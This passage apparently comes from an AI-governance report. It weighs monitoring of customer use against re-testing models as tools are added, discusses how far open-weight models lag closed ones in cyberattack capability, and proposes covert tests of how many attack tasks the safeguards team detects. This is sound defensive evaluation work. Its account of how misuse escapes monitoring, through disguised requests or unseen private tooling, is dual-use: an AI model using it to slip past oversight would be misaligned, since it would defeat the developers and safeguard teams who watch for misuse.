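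The lag varies. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But two closed models improved sharply in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI produced with the US government's testing centre, found that the open model Kimi K3 was still well below the newest leading models in July. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyberattack skills at six to seven months. None of these estimates applies to biology or other dangers.

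Hosted services can still block misuse after open models catch up. A cloud laboratory can refuse an order whichever model wrote it, and a bank can block a payment. But if someone runs an open-weight model with private tools on their own computers, the model's developer, the registries and any authority that counts public tools can't see it, and the victim may be the first to notice the misuse.

### Whether monitoring could replace re-testing

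Because re-testing is expensive, a developer might prefer to spend the money on monitoring real use. Customers try far more combinations of tools than any team of testers can, and they do so on real systems. Monitoring would also spare the developer from testing tools that nobody uses. The 2025 campaign supports this argument, since monitoring revealed it without anyone having to guess which tools the attackers would choose.

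But monitoring can detect only what somebody has already tried, and in the 2025 case some attacks succeeded. Suppose monitoring has a 40% chance of catching each campaign that uses a new combination, independently of the others. On average, 1.5 campaigns would escape notice before the first detection ((1 − 0.4) / 0.4), and the chance of missing the first three would be 22%. A developer might tolerate that for petty fraud, but not for help with a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic.

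A quiet period is also hard to interpret. If the developer of Example-4 sees no network attacks for six months, the model may be incapable of them, attackers may be using something else, or they may have disguised their requests. A capability test can distinguish the first explanation from the other two. It can also warn the developer about a tool before attackers adopt it.

Monitoring is more useful for deciding what to test. If testers see in the logs that hundreds of customers have connected the same new scanner, they can test it before one that nobody has installed, though popularity shouldn't be their only criterion.

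The tests can also measure how well the monitoring works. Testers can run the attack tasks against their own simulated networks from an ordinary customer account, after telling the safeguards team's managers but not its reviewers. If Example-4 can solve 11 tasks and the monitoring detects only 4 of those attacks, a month with few alerts should give the developer little reassurance.
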